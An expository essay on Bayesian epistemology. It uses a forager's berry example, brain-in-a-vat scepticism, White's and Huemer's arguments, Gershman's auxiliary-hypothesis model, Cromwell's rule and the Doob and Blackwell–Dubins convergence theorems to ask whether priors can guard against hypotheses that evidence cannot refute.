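# Can an agent's prior beliefs protect it against hypotheses that evidence cannot refute?

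## Priors, evidence and the ways a hypothesis can escape refutation

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a learner, whether a person, an animal or a machine, should believe something and how that belief should change with evidence. On the Bayesian account, a learner gives each of several rival hypotheses a starting probability, called a prior, and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule whenever it observes something new. The priors have to come from somewhere other than the new evidence, but they usually matter less as observations accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that experience washes them out over a long enough period.

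Some hypotheses predict exactly what the learner would see anyway. Evidence cannot count against such a hypothesis, however long the learner waits, so its credence (the learner's degree of belief in it) stays roughly where it started. If the hypothesis concerns poison, or whether the visible world exists at all, the learner may act on it for a lifetime. The only defence is the choice of starting probabilities, and it is not obvious how much that choice can achieve or what the learner loses by it.

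### Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability the learner gives it after taking that evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true. The term "likelihood" often confuses newcomers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it an unfortunate choice. It measures how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, not how probable the hypothesis is.

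Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under its rival. Take a forager who finds a bush of red berries and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are deadly and a 90% chance that they are harmless. Her prior odds are 1 to 9. She then watches a monkey eat some. A monkey, she reckons, would survive a deadly berry one time in five and would certainly survive a harmless one, so when the monkey is still swinging about the next day the likelihood ratio is 1/5. The odds fall to 1 to 45, and her suspicion drops from 10% to about 2%. Two more healthy monkeys would take it below 0.1%, as long as their fates are independent. (If the whole troop shares one inherited tolerance, the later monkeys add very little.)

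In this scheme, evidence affects the result only through the likelihood ratio, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. If a hypothesis gave probability zero to what happened, its posterior probability is zero, which is the Bayesian version of falsification. Even without falsification, strong evidence can overcome a very lopsided prior. If someone initially thinks one hypothesis is 1,000 times more plausible than another, but the evidence is more than 100,000 times likelier under the second, their credence in the first will fall below 1%.

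Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change a person's relative confidence in two hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that a learner updates by dropping every possibility the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest by a common factor. If two possibilities both fit the evidence, a person who was twice as confident in one as in the other therefore remains so.

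### How a suspicion can outlast the evidence

Suppose the forager suspects that the berry destroys the soul of anyone who eats it, while the body goes on walking, talking and remembering exactly as before. The rival hypothesis is that the berry does nothing. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation, so no meal, autopsy or confession could tell them apart. Two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible test, even one that nobody will ever run, has an outcome to which they give different probabilities. No such test exists for these two, so a 10% suspicion would stay at 10% even if she ate the berry daily and watched her whole tribe do the same.

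An agent's credence in a hypothesis that evidence cannot refute can even grow. Suppose she starts with 81% credence that a berry is harmless, 10% that it is an ordinary poison and 9% that it destroys souls. Her tribe eats the berry and thrives, which rules out ordinary poison. Her credence in the other two hypotheses then rises proportionally, so the soul hypothesis goes from 9% to 10%.

The econometrics paper *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024), following earlier work by Giacomini and Kitagawa, divides a prior into two parts. The updatable part covers what pattern the data will follow, and the non-updatable part distributes credence among the underlying structures that would produce that pattern. The forager's updatable beliefs concern whether eaters fall ill. Her nine-to-one split between "harmless" and "soul-destroying", given that they do not, is non-updatable, so no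 observation will change it. The sceptical scenarios of philosophy, such as the idea that all experience is a simulation, have the same structure.

Many gaps in real data are similar but less permanent. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes a decision maker who must approve or reject a policy for one population but has data only from a study of another. The study provides evidence about the effect among its own subjects. The effect in the target population may differ from that by up to a known amount, and the data are equally likely under every value in that range. A larger study could not distinguish between these values, but a trial in the target population could.

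The forager can put herself in a similar position without meaning to. Suppose she again has the ordinary fear that the berry kills, and she never eats it or sees any person or animal eat it. Each day she walks past a bush with red berries, as she would expect under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio for each day is 1, so a suspicion of 10% is still 10% after 1,000 days. The hypothesis is testable, and seeing one monkey eat the berry would largely settle it, but her own behaviour keeps her from refuting it. A neighbour with other habits might refute it within a week, while she goes on suspecting it for the rest of her life. Priors that make disaster seem likely enough for an agent to avoid the test for ever are known in the literature as dogmatic priors.

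A bolder forager eats the berry every day and stays well. This rules out the hypothesis that the berry always kills, but not the hypothesis that it kills only in a drought, when the plant concentrates its toxin. The drought hypothesis and the hypothesis that the berry is always safe both predict that she will stay well in a wet year, so each meal then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even twenty wet years of daily meals leave the odds unchanged. The first meal in a drought would show which hypothesis is true, but if the berry is deadly then, she can use the answer only if somebody else eats first.

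*Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, illustrates the same difficulty starkly with three hypotheses: that the Sun exploded in 1999, that history went as it did and the Sun will not rise tomorrow, and that history went as it did and the Sun will rise. Past observations rule out the first but fit the other two equally well. Anyone who expects a sunrise must therefore have considered the third more likely than the second before seeing any evidence. The rule of updating does not supply this expectation. Depending on the prior, a hundred black ravens in a row may raise or lower a learner's credence that the next will be black, and a forager with a strange but consistent prior could take twenty years of eating the berry safely as a sign that it is about to become harmful.

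### Elastic hypotheses

The forager's neighbour believes that a spirit lives in the bush and decides what happens to each person who eats from it. If the eater is well the next morning, the spirit was pleased, and if the eater is sick, it was angry. Nothing that happens to anyone contradicts this. The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, made the same complaint about the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation, and an Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory could not explain. He thought this was a weakness, though admirers saw it as the theories' great strength, and he concluded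 that a theory which no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence can count against a hypothesis by degrees, rather than all or nothing as in Popper's account, and even a hypothesis that allows every outcome is not immune. The probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so it cannot give a high probability to each. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay shared out among the outcomes, where putting more on one leaves less for the others.

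The effect builds up quickly. Suppose the forager's own view is that the berry is wholesome and that nine eaters in ten will be well the next morning, the tenth having caught something else. The spirit might go either way, so the neighbour's hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to each eater being well. Ten people eat, and all ten are well. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

and the odds move by a factor of about 357 against the spirit. A neighbour who began 90% sure of the spirit, with the other 10% on the forager's view, would end at about 2.5%, although no single morning contradicted her.

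In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) compared two explanations for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets explains only part of the shift. A value from the early 1920s put the unexplained part at 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with a standard error of about 2. Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. The alternative was a "fudged Newtonian" theory, meaning Newton's gravity plus some adjustable extra, such as an unseen planet, a ring of matter around the Sun or a slightly altered law of attraction. Such a theory could be tuned to match the observation perfectly, but before tuning it allowed almost any value. Jefferys and Berger represented that freedom by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. The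 probability density at the observed value was then 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the fudged one, a ratio of 28.6 to 1.

The figure of 50 could be called arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every possible width for the bell curve and found that the ratio never fell below 27.76. When they allowed any symmetrical curve that declines away from zero, Einstein's theory was still favored by at least 15 to 1. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference to the conclusion about Mercury, but it may matter more in other problems.

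A defender who replies that the spirit was evidently pleased on all ten mornings, and that the outcome was therefore certain, is choosing the spirit's setting after seeing the data. According to *It's all in your head* (2026), the automatic penalty on flexible models comes from averaging over their unknown settings, whereas the defender has picked the best one. Ten mornings of "well" or "sick" can go 1,024 ways. A believer with no forecast has to divide her credence among 1,024 versions of the spirit, so the version that fits started with about a thousandth of it. She could escape the penalty by declaring in advance that the spirit will behave exactly as a wholesome berry would. But her hypothesis would then no longer be elastic. It would make the same predictions as its rival, as the soul hypothesis did, and her conclusion would depend on how much credence she gave that version before the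 first meal.

An elastic hypothesis is at a disadvantage only when it is compared with a sharper rival that proves right. If six of the ten eaters had been well and four sick, the odds would have moved about 18 to 1 in favour of the spirit, because the forager's confident forecast would have failed four times. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, make the general point that a test always compares a claim with some alternative. One white swan is enough to favour "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it barely helps to decide between the first claim and "fewer than 80% are white". They also borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a month of 30 days, 4,060 patterns of rain fit the vague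 forecast and one fits the exact forecast. If the rain falls on the named days, both theories are right, but the odds shift 4,060 to 1 towards the exact one, assuming that the vague theory spread its probability evenly over the patterns.

### Keeping a belief weak and keeping conduct sound

Elastic hypotheses don't need a specially low prior to keep them weak if there is a good rival and enough data. But for the lost soul, the untasted berry and the drought, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 for as long as the learner's situation lasts, so any of these suspicions will be weak only if the forager starts with it weak. The usual reason for starting that way is simplicity, since a berry that does nothing is simpler than one that destroys undetectable souls. This reason is weaker than it looks, because simplicity depends on the language used to state the hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*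 (2026) notes that an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another.

A hypothesis with a low prior may still be true. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the disagreement back to Epicurus, who held that one should never discard a theory consistent with the observations, and to William of Ockham, whose razor they read as advice to discard all but the simplest. A Bayesian can compromise by keeping every theory and weighting them unequally. When evidence may still arrive, the difference between a tiny weight and zero matters a great deal. Suppose the berry is in fact deadly, and each death among those who eat it is twenty times more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. A forager who started at one in a million will think the berry more likely deadly than not after five deaths, but one who started at zero never will, because zero multiplied by any likelihood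 ratio is zero. No evidence is coming on the soul hypothesis, so starting at one in a million rather than zero hardly affects belief, and if dismissing the hypothesis is a mistake, nothing will ever correct it. A prior also leaves out hypotheses nobody has thought of. Doctors may not have identified every disease a patient could have, so evidence that rules out all the known candidates but one does not prove the one that remains.

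Holding a belief weakly does not ensure sound action, because action also depends on what the learner stands to gain or lose. If a meal of berries is worth 1 unit to a forager and her death would be a loss of 10,000, then a 0.1% suspicion that the berries are deadly carries an expected loss of 10 units, and she will leave them alone. On these numbers, her suspicion would have to fall below about one in 10,000 before eating made sense. By contrast, a forager with plenty of other fruit can keep a 10% suspicion all her life without being worse off, since she loses almost nothing by avoiding one bush.

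She might therefore leave her beliefs as they are and protect herself with a rule about what to eat. One such rule is to ignore any danger she considers less likely than 1%. This would free her from many idle fears, but if she thought a deadly berry had only a half a per cent chance of being poisonous, she would eat it and die. Another rule is to avoid every food she has the slightest doubt about. This would keep her safe from poison, but she might starve in a famine when safe berries were available.

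## Hypotheses that fit every possible observation

A sceptical scenario is a possible situation in which everything would look to a person as it does now, but most of her beliefs about some broad subject would be false. The usual modern example is the brain in a vat, which scientists keep alive while a computer gives it the experiences of someone who walks about, sees tables and eats lunch. The berry that secretly destroys souls was a hypothesis of this kind about a single plant, whereas the vat hypothesis covers everything the person perceives, including any instrument she might use to test it. Even if a scan showed a brain inside her skull, the computer could have produced that experience.

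### Why looking at one's hands does not help

Let V be the hypothesis that a person is a handless brain in a vat having experiences as of hands, and let E be the fact that she seems to see hands. V includes E, so the probability of E given V is 1. Two lines of algebra then settle what E can do to V:

P(V | E) = P(V) × P(E | V) / P(E) = P(V) / P(E)

P(E) is at most 1, so P(V | E) is at least P(V).

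The same holds for any hypothesis that entails the evidence. Its probability does not change if the evidence was already certain, and otherwise it rises. If the person gave V a probability of 1% and thought there was a 50% chance that she would seem to see hands, then seeming to see them raises the probability of V to 2%.

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, used this to argue that experience cannot be what entitles anyone to reject such a scenario. If she has hands, V is false, so she can't be more confident that she has hands than that V is false. And her confidence that V is false did not go up when she looked. Therefore

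confidence in hands after looking ≤ confidence that V is false before looking.

Someone who looks at her hands and ends up 99% sure that she has them must have been at least 99% sure, before looking, that she was not a handless brain with the experience of seeing hands. White concluded that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has some independent justification for denying the sceptical alternatives. In Bayesian terms, those alternatives must already have a low prior probability.

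The course notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) give White's illustration. While Jack is asleep, somebody draws one of three cards at random. If it is card A, they cut off Jack's hands and replace them with perfect fakes. If it is card B, they leave his hands alone, and if it is card C, they cut them off and do not replace them. Jack knows the setup and wakes with his arms under the sheets. His credence that he does not have fake hands should be 2/3. He then lifts his arms and sees what look like hands, which rules out card C. His credence that he does not have fake hands should now fall to 1/2, while his credence that he has real hands rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

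The fall is tiny when nearly everyone has real hands. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 950 have real hands, 10 have convincing fakes and 40 have neither. A woman walks by with her hands in her pockets, and the chance that she does not have fakes is 99%. She then waves, which rules out her having neither, and the chance falls to 950 in 960, or about 98.96%. An onlooker can still be very confident that the hand is real, but only because fakes are rare in the town, which a census could establish. No census could establish that brains in vats are rare.

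### Can experience justify the belief directly?

White was arguing against a view that the philosopher James Pryor holds and calls dogmatism, which is unrelated to dogmatic priors. According to Pryor, if it looks to someone as if there is a hand in front of her, she thereby has some reason to believe that there is one, and she needs no earlier reason to reject the vat hypothesis. She would lose this justification if she had grounds to suspect a trick. Moretti notes in *In defence of dogmatism* that this fits ordinary practice well. Someone asked why she thinks there is an apple on the table says that she sees it, and it would be odd to add that she has reasons to trust her eyes.

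Pryor answered White in 2013. In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller cites that answer for comparison with his own, which disputes one step of the derivation. White's argument assumes that the person learns only E, a fact about her own experience, by looking. A dogmatist thinks the experience also bears directly on whether she has hands. Miller therefore lets it raise her credence in "I have hands", using Richard Jeffrey's form of updating, in which experience can move a credence to a value short of 1 and the other credences adjust in proportion.

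Suppose she starts with 60% on having hands, 30% on V, and 10% on having no hands and no appearance of any. If she learns only E, the last possibility is ruled out and V rises to 33%. If instead the experience raises her credence in hands to 99%, the remaining 1% is split three to one between V and the last possibility, so V falls to 0.75%. The arithmetic is sound and White's inequality no longer applies, but nothing in it explains why the figure should be 99%. A brain in a vat would have the same experience and could make the same jump. Jack has good reason to suspect fakes, so he would be wrong to make it, as dogmatists agree. A learner who updates this way must already have some policy on which experiences may raise which beliefs, how far, and under what degree of suspicion. That policy plays most of the role that White assigned to the prior. Hong also finds Pryor's own 2013 reply not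 very successful.

White has another argument that does not depend on how experience enters the formula. It involves a "super-fake hand", which looks like a hand and prevents anyone from getting evidence that it isn't one. A man is about to raise his arms in front of an observer. If no hand appears, or one appears along with some reason for suspicion, he has no super-fake hand. If a hand appears with no reason for suspicion, then according to the dogmatist the observer may believe that it is real. She can work this out beforehand, so she knows that, whatever happens, she will be justified in denying that he has a super-fake hand. It therefore seems that she is already justified in denying it.

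Brian Weatherson responded to White in 2007 by giving up the rule that learning always goes by conditionalisation, or updating by Bayes' rule. *Probability and Scepticism* (Weatherson 2014) explains that the rule implies a rational learner has settled, before any inquiry, how strongly every possible piece of evidence would support every hypothesis, and then only has to collect the evidence. Weatherson finds this very implausible, because sometimes people can see what a piece of evidence supports only once they have it. That seems right about science, where a strange result can lead to a theory nobody had considered. It is less clear how this helps with the vat hypothesis, which the learner has already considered and which fits her new experience as well as it fitted the old. She would need some way to tell whether she had understood her evidence better or had changed her mind because it was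 convenient.

Weatherson also allows another response, which is to accept that people can know, fallibly and before any experience, that if things look this way then there are hands. This concedes White's point about the prior.

A more radical proposal is to change the logic. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, show that the theorem fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. In this logic, seeing an apparent hand can raise the probability of "this is not a deceptive appearance" from any low value to 1. They add that a person who is merely unsure which logic is correct can take advantage of this. However, the learner in their model gives probability zero from the start to the deception, in which there is an appearance of a hand and no hand. The evidence raises the probability of the deception's denial, which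 in this logic can start low even if the deception itself has probability zero.

The paper *On having no reason* disputes the assumption that evidence supports a hypothesis only when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Someone new to a card game may spread her credence evenly over the outcomes out of ignorance, then learn from the rules that the outcomes are equally likely. She now has a reason for her credence, though it has not changed. This is a fair objection to equating justification with credence. But someone who must bet or act on whether she is a brain in a vat still needs a credence, and White's inequality still limits it.

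### The trade between likelihood and prior

If the prior must be low, somebody should say why. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, offers a reason that does not simply assume that the world is real. He starts from the sceptic's argument, which in outline has five premises:

1. A person is justified in believing in the real world only if she is justified in rejecting the vat.
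2. She is justified in rejecting the vat only if she has a reason that does not depend on experience, or if her experience is evidence against it.
3. She has no reason that does not depend on experience.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that her experiences would be just as they are.
5. Evidence that a hypothesis predicts is not evidence against it.

It follows that she isn't justified in believing in the real world. Huemer replies that "vat hypothesis" can be read broadly or narrowly, and that the argument fails on both readings.

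On the broad reading, the hypothesis is only that scientists are stimulating a brain so that it has experiences of some kind. Premise 4 is then false, because the brain could have almost any experiences. Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. He thinks nearly every possible sequence of experiences would be just as meaningless. Even if the scientists had an aim and did not stimulate the brain at random, they might want to give it pleasure, make art or comedy, or produce only the sensation of purple. Their computer might also lag or crash, and their program might have bugs. Only a narrow range of aims, machines and skills would produce an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century with no glitches. Ordinary experience therefore counts against the broad hypothesis.

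The narrow reading adds that the scientists reproduce the experiences of a normal person. Premise 4 is now true, but premise 3 is false. The narrow hypothesis is the broad one plus an extra claim, so

P(narrow vat) = P(broad vat) × P(ordinary experience | broad vat)

and if the last term is small, the prior is small before anyone has looked at anything.

Some invented figures show how exact the trade-off is. Suppose the real-world and broad vat hypotheses have equal priors, and coherent, everyday experience has a probability of 0.5 if the world is real and 0.001 if there is a vat.

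| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of ordinary experience | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Broad vat | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Narrow vat (a part of the broad vat) | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The real world is 500 times as probable as the vat whether or not the vat hypothesis is tailored, because tailoring multiplies its likelihood by 1,000 and divides its prior by 1,000. White's theorem holds here as well, since experience raises the probability of the narrow vat hypothesis from 0.05% to about 0.2%, which is still negligible.

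### Testing Huemer's premises

A sceptic can object that "The world is real" doesn't predict anyone's particular life either, since a creature with reliable senses might have been an octopus or lived on Mars. Huemer accepts this, so he compares the hypotheses only on broad features of experience, such as the apparent persistence of objects and the absence of glitches. The sceptic may add that a real world could have been chaotic, in which case accurate perception would also look like static. To predict coherence, the real-world hypothesis must include lasting objects that obey laws. But the vat hypothesis already includes these, because a vat, a brain and a computer are lasting objects. If both hypotheses include a lawful world, only the one on which we perceive that world leads us to expect coherent experience.

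A more serious weakness is the low probability Huemer assigns to ordinary experience if the learner is a brain in a vat. He derives it from the principle of indifference, under which a learner with no reason to favour any possibility treats them all as equally likely. The result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Huemer's own example is a journey of 100 miles that took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, and he thinks indifference should apply to the quantity that explains the other.

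For the vat, that means spreading credence over the scientists' aims and equipment rather than over experiences. Huemer thinks the real-world hypothesis comes out far ahead on either method, and that a sceptic who disagrees should produce a natural way of dividing the possibilities on which it doesn't. But the size of the lead depends on the method, because indifference over experiences makes a normal life almost impossible for a brain in a vat, while indifference over aims makes it unusual by an amount that Huemer declines to estimate. If the figure in the table were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the real world would lead by only 5 to 1, and a person who began with equal priors should put the chance that she is in a vat at 17%.

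Huemer also assumes that the broad vat hypothesis does not have a vastly higher prior than the real-world hypothesis. He argues that the two are about equally simple and general, and that the real-world hypothesis is, if anything, more intuitive. Few people will object, but a learner with an odd prior could do so without violating the probability axioms. Huemer explicitly addresses his argument to people who accept that some probabilities are correct before any evidence, and that we have some insight into which.

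Finally, one might doubt that improbability is enough reason to reject a hypothesis, since many people hesitate to say outright that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Huemer answers that we know some ticket will win, so anyone who reasons this way about every ticket must be wrong once, whereas we don't know that any sceptical scenario is true.

### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan debated the argument with Huemer in an online book club on *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*. Caplan granted that adding detail to the vat hypothesis lowers its prior, but asked, "But why 'low'?" He pointed out that people in fiction mostly use vats to simulate reality. He thought the argument still depended on a high prior for the real world relative to all the alternatives.

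Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that the generic brain-in-a-vat hypothesis can start with the same probability as the real-world hypothesis and still end up less probable given our experience. Only a tiny fraction of the possible motives and abilities would lead vat owners to simulate an average life perfectly. Films show perfect simulations because they make good stories, so they are little evidence of what real vat owners would do.

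He is right about films, and his argument improves on simply declaring the real world probable. A learner can treat vat and world even-handedly, apply a general principle, and arrive at a low probability for the narrow vat. But Caplan is right that this probability comes from something fixed in advance. No one has observed a population of vat laboratories, so any estimate of the share that would simulate ordinary lives is a prior judgement. If half would, the real world and the vat in the table would come out equal, and only a low prior for vats of any kind would separate them.

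If a sceptic found a mechanism that could produce only experiences like ours, Huemer would take that theory seriously, as astronomers came to take Copernicus seriously, and would no longer call it a sceptical scenario. This seems the right attitude, but it means that his argument can't rule out deception in general. He has to make it again for each new story about who the deceivers are and what they want.

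### Does simplicity justify the low prior?

If we count the things each hypothesis requires, the vat hypothesis may be simpler than the real-world hypothesis. Huemer notes in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that if our experiences are accurate, then giraffes, eight planets and Mount Rushmore must all exist, whereas the vat hypothesis requires only the scientists, a brain and some equipment. Someone who thinks the real world is the simpler or better explanation can count laws instead of objects, or measure the length of a program that would generate the experiences, but must then defend that choice of measure.

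Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity and the real world came out simpler than the vat, this would justify a low prior for the vat only if simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. For ordinary hypotheses there is some evidence of this, since scientists can check how often simple theories have gone on to predict new results. But a brain in a narrow vat would seem to remember exactly the same record of success, so using that record as evidence against the vat would be like the colour vision test that White describes. Someone looks at a series of cards, writes down "this looks red, and it is red", "this looks blue, and it is blue", and concludes after fifty cards that her colour vision is perfect.

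In *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends the low prior differently. He argues that all inductive reasoning needs a bias against scenarios in which the evidence misleads. For example, a bird-watcher who has seen 112 black ravens and expects the next one to be black is relying on a prior that favours regularity. He adds that once we accept such a bias for ravens, we have no good reason to reject it for perception.

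This is probably the best defence available. It shows that anyone who objects in principle to low priors for sceptical scenarios must also give up expecting black ravens. It doesn't show how low the prior for the vat should be, and the two cases differ in that the next raven can prove the bird-watcher wrong.

Dogmatists also face this problem. Moretti thinks it is controversial whether explanatory merit may determine priors, but that if it may, dogmatism probably adds nothing to the case against the sceptic. Huemer, who defends a similar view of perception, says his view resembles giving a high prior to "Stuff is generally the way it appears". He suspects that rationality requires this. If so, treating the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis as improbable is part of what we mean by reasoning well, and simplicity describes our preference against that hypothesis more than it supports it.

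### How a central belief can shelter behind others

The sceptic rescues the vat hypothesis by adding an assumption about what the scientists want. People defend ordinary beliefs against contrary evidence in a similar way, and they are often right to do so. For example, astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. But the theory gave a definite orbit only with the auxiliary assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams dropped that assumption and calculated in 1845 where such a planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune a year later.

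The psychologist Samuel Gershman analyses such rescues with a Bayesian model. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, considers a central belief and an auxiliary assumption that jointly rule out what was then observed, so at least one is false. He adopts a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which in the form of odds comes to this:

posterior odds of the central belief = prior odds × (1 − probability of the auxiliary, given the central belief)

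Suppose an astronomer is 90% sure of Newton's theory and thinks that, if it is true, there is an even chance that the list of planets is complete. An observation then shows that the theory and a complete list cannot both be right. Her odds on Newton fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so she is still 82% sure of the theory and thinks the list is more likely to be wrong. If she had also been 90% sure of the list, her confidence in Newton would have dropped to 47%. She can therefore keep most of her confidence without wishful thinking, because a well-supported belief loses little when the evidence contradicts it only in combination with a doubtful assumption.

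The formula assumes that whatever replaces the failed auxiliary would have made the observation certain. Gershman justifies this by supposing that people consider only a few auxiliary hypotheses and expect causes to work almost without exception, and he cites experiments with children and adults in support. The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption. If an unknown planet had only a one in ten chance of producing the observed wobble, while the wobble was certain if Newton was wrong, the first astronomer's confidence would fall to 31%.

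Gershman's model distinguishes good rescues from bad ones only by their priors and likelihoods. Le Verrier later attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it. His hypothesis was reasonable given the record of Newton's theory and the recent success with Neptune. Further observation could also show it to be false, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit without the planet. Rescuing a belief is reasonable when earlier evidence justifies the belief's high prior and the rescue was fairly plausible beforehand. It is much safer if the rescue can be tested separately, as a planet can with a telescope.

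Repeated rescues also erode confidence in the central belief, provided that each needs a new excuse. If the astronomer met four anomalies in a row, each with an independent even chance that the relevant auxiliary was wrong, her confidence in Newton would fall from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and then 36%. A single excuse that covers every anomaly avoids these repeated losses. Someone who decides that hostile researchers fabricate their results loses some confidence in her central belief when she first needs the excuse, but no later study lowers it further. Gershman discusses a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Supporters became surer that it worked, and opponents became surer that it did not. Later work showed that Bayesian learners could do the same if they suspected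 researchers of bias. As Gershman acknowledges, it is unsettled whether real people reason this way, and Mandelbaum argues that belief change works more like an immune system that protects the self.

The hypothesis that we are brains in a vat can fit any observation, because its defender can always say that the scientists in charge of the vat wanted it that way. Suppose two people consider a vat programmed to show exactly what the real world would have shown, and one gives it a probability of 0.2% while the other gives it 40%. Comparing notes for a lifetime will not change either number, and neither person will ever make a forecast that fails where the other's succeeds. They differ only in their priors, and no evidence either of them receives can show which prior was better.

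## Open-minded priors and the theorems on reaching the truth

The surest way to keep a hypothesis from misleading a learner is to give it a prior of zero. A forager with no credence in the soul-destroying berry will never skip a meal because of it. But no evidence can ever raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, so a forager who gave a prior of zero to a berry being poisonous could never learn that it was.

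### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to assign a prior of zero only to logical contradictions and a prior of one only to logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the Moon is made of green cheese. A learner may give it a probability of one in a million, but if she gives it zero, her probability will stay at zero even if astronauts return with samples of cheese.

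A prior of zero also expresses more confidence than evidence can usually produce. Suppose a learner starts with 1% credence in a hypothesis and then makes twenty observations, each ten times less likely under it than under its rival. Her credence falls to about one in 10²², but not to zero. Only an observation that the hypothesis ruled out completely could reduce it to zero. So she would be entitled to start at zero only if she already knew that the hypothesis was false, which is what she was trying to find out.

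Assigning a hypothesis zero prior probability does not interfere with learning if no evidence could ever bear on it. But an agent who tries to limit zeros to such hypotheses may misjudge some of them, because people are poor at predicting what will stay untestable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its light.

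Nobody can follow Cromwell's rule exactly, however. Suppose the forager thinks each eater has the same fixed chance of falling ill, which could be any number between 0 and 1. There are too many such numbers for each to have a positive probability. If she spreads her credence evenly, an exact value such as 0.3 gets zero, but every interval around 0.3 gets something, which is enough for her to learn. Belot (2013) explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* that David Freedman proved a more general result in 1963. When each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, a learner can count on converging to the true chances if and only if her prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. A prior that does this for all possible chances has full support. When a trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, full support is not enough. Freedman constructed priors that give positive probability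 to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead the learner to near-certainty in a particular falsehood.

### What Doob, Blackwell and Dubins proved

The idea that experience washes out priors has precise versions, and the mathematician Joseph Doob proved one in 1953. Imagine an endless series of coin tosses. Call the whole sequence x and the first n results hₙ. Let H be a hypothesis that the whole sequence would settle, and let I(x) be 1 if H is true of x and 0 if it is false. In the form given by Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, the theorem is

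P{x : P(H | hₙ) → I(x) as n → ∞} = 1

The learner is certain that her credence in H will approach 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false, provided she updates by Bayes' rule and her probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up even when the list is infinite. It matters because it guarantees that some claim about a finite number of tosses matches H as closely as she likes, so she expects a long enough record of tosses to come close to settling whether H is true.

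The outer P in the formula is the learner's own prior, so the theorem concerns her confidence that she will reach the truth. Suppose she is certain from the start that a coin is fair, and let H be the hypothesis that half of all tosses will be heads in the long run. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, she will still give H a probability of 1 forever. She meets all of Doob's conditions, and she was certain she would reach the truth because she was already certain of H. Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive if it leads a learner to certainty in a falsehood, and they stress that she cannot tell this certainty from certainty in a truth.

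David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about two learners who see the same evidence. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, set it out with a measure of disagreement:

ρₙ = the largest gap |P₁(E | hₙ) − P₂(E | hₙ)| over all events E

(Strictly, ρₙ is the least upper bound of these gaps.) If the two learners assign positive probability to the same events, both are certain that ρₙ will shrink to zero. The events that ρₙ covers include claims about the distant future, so the two come to agree about nearly everything the observations could settle.

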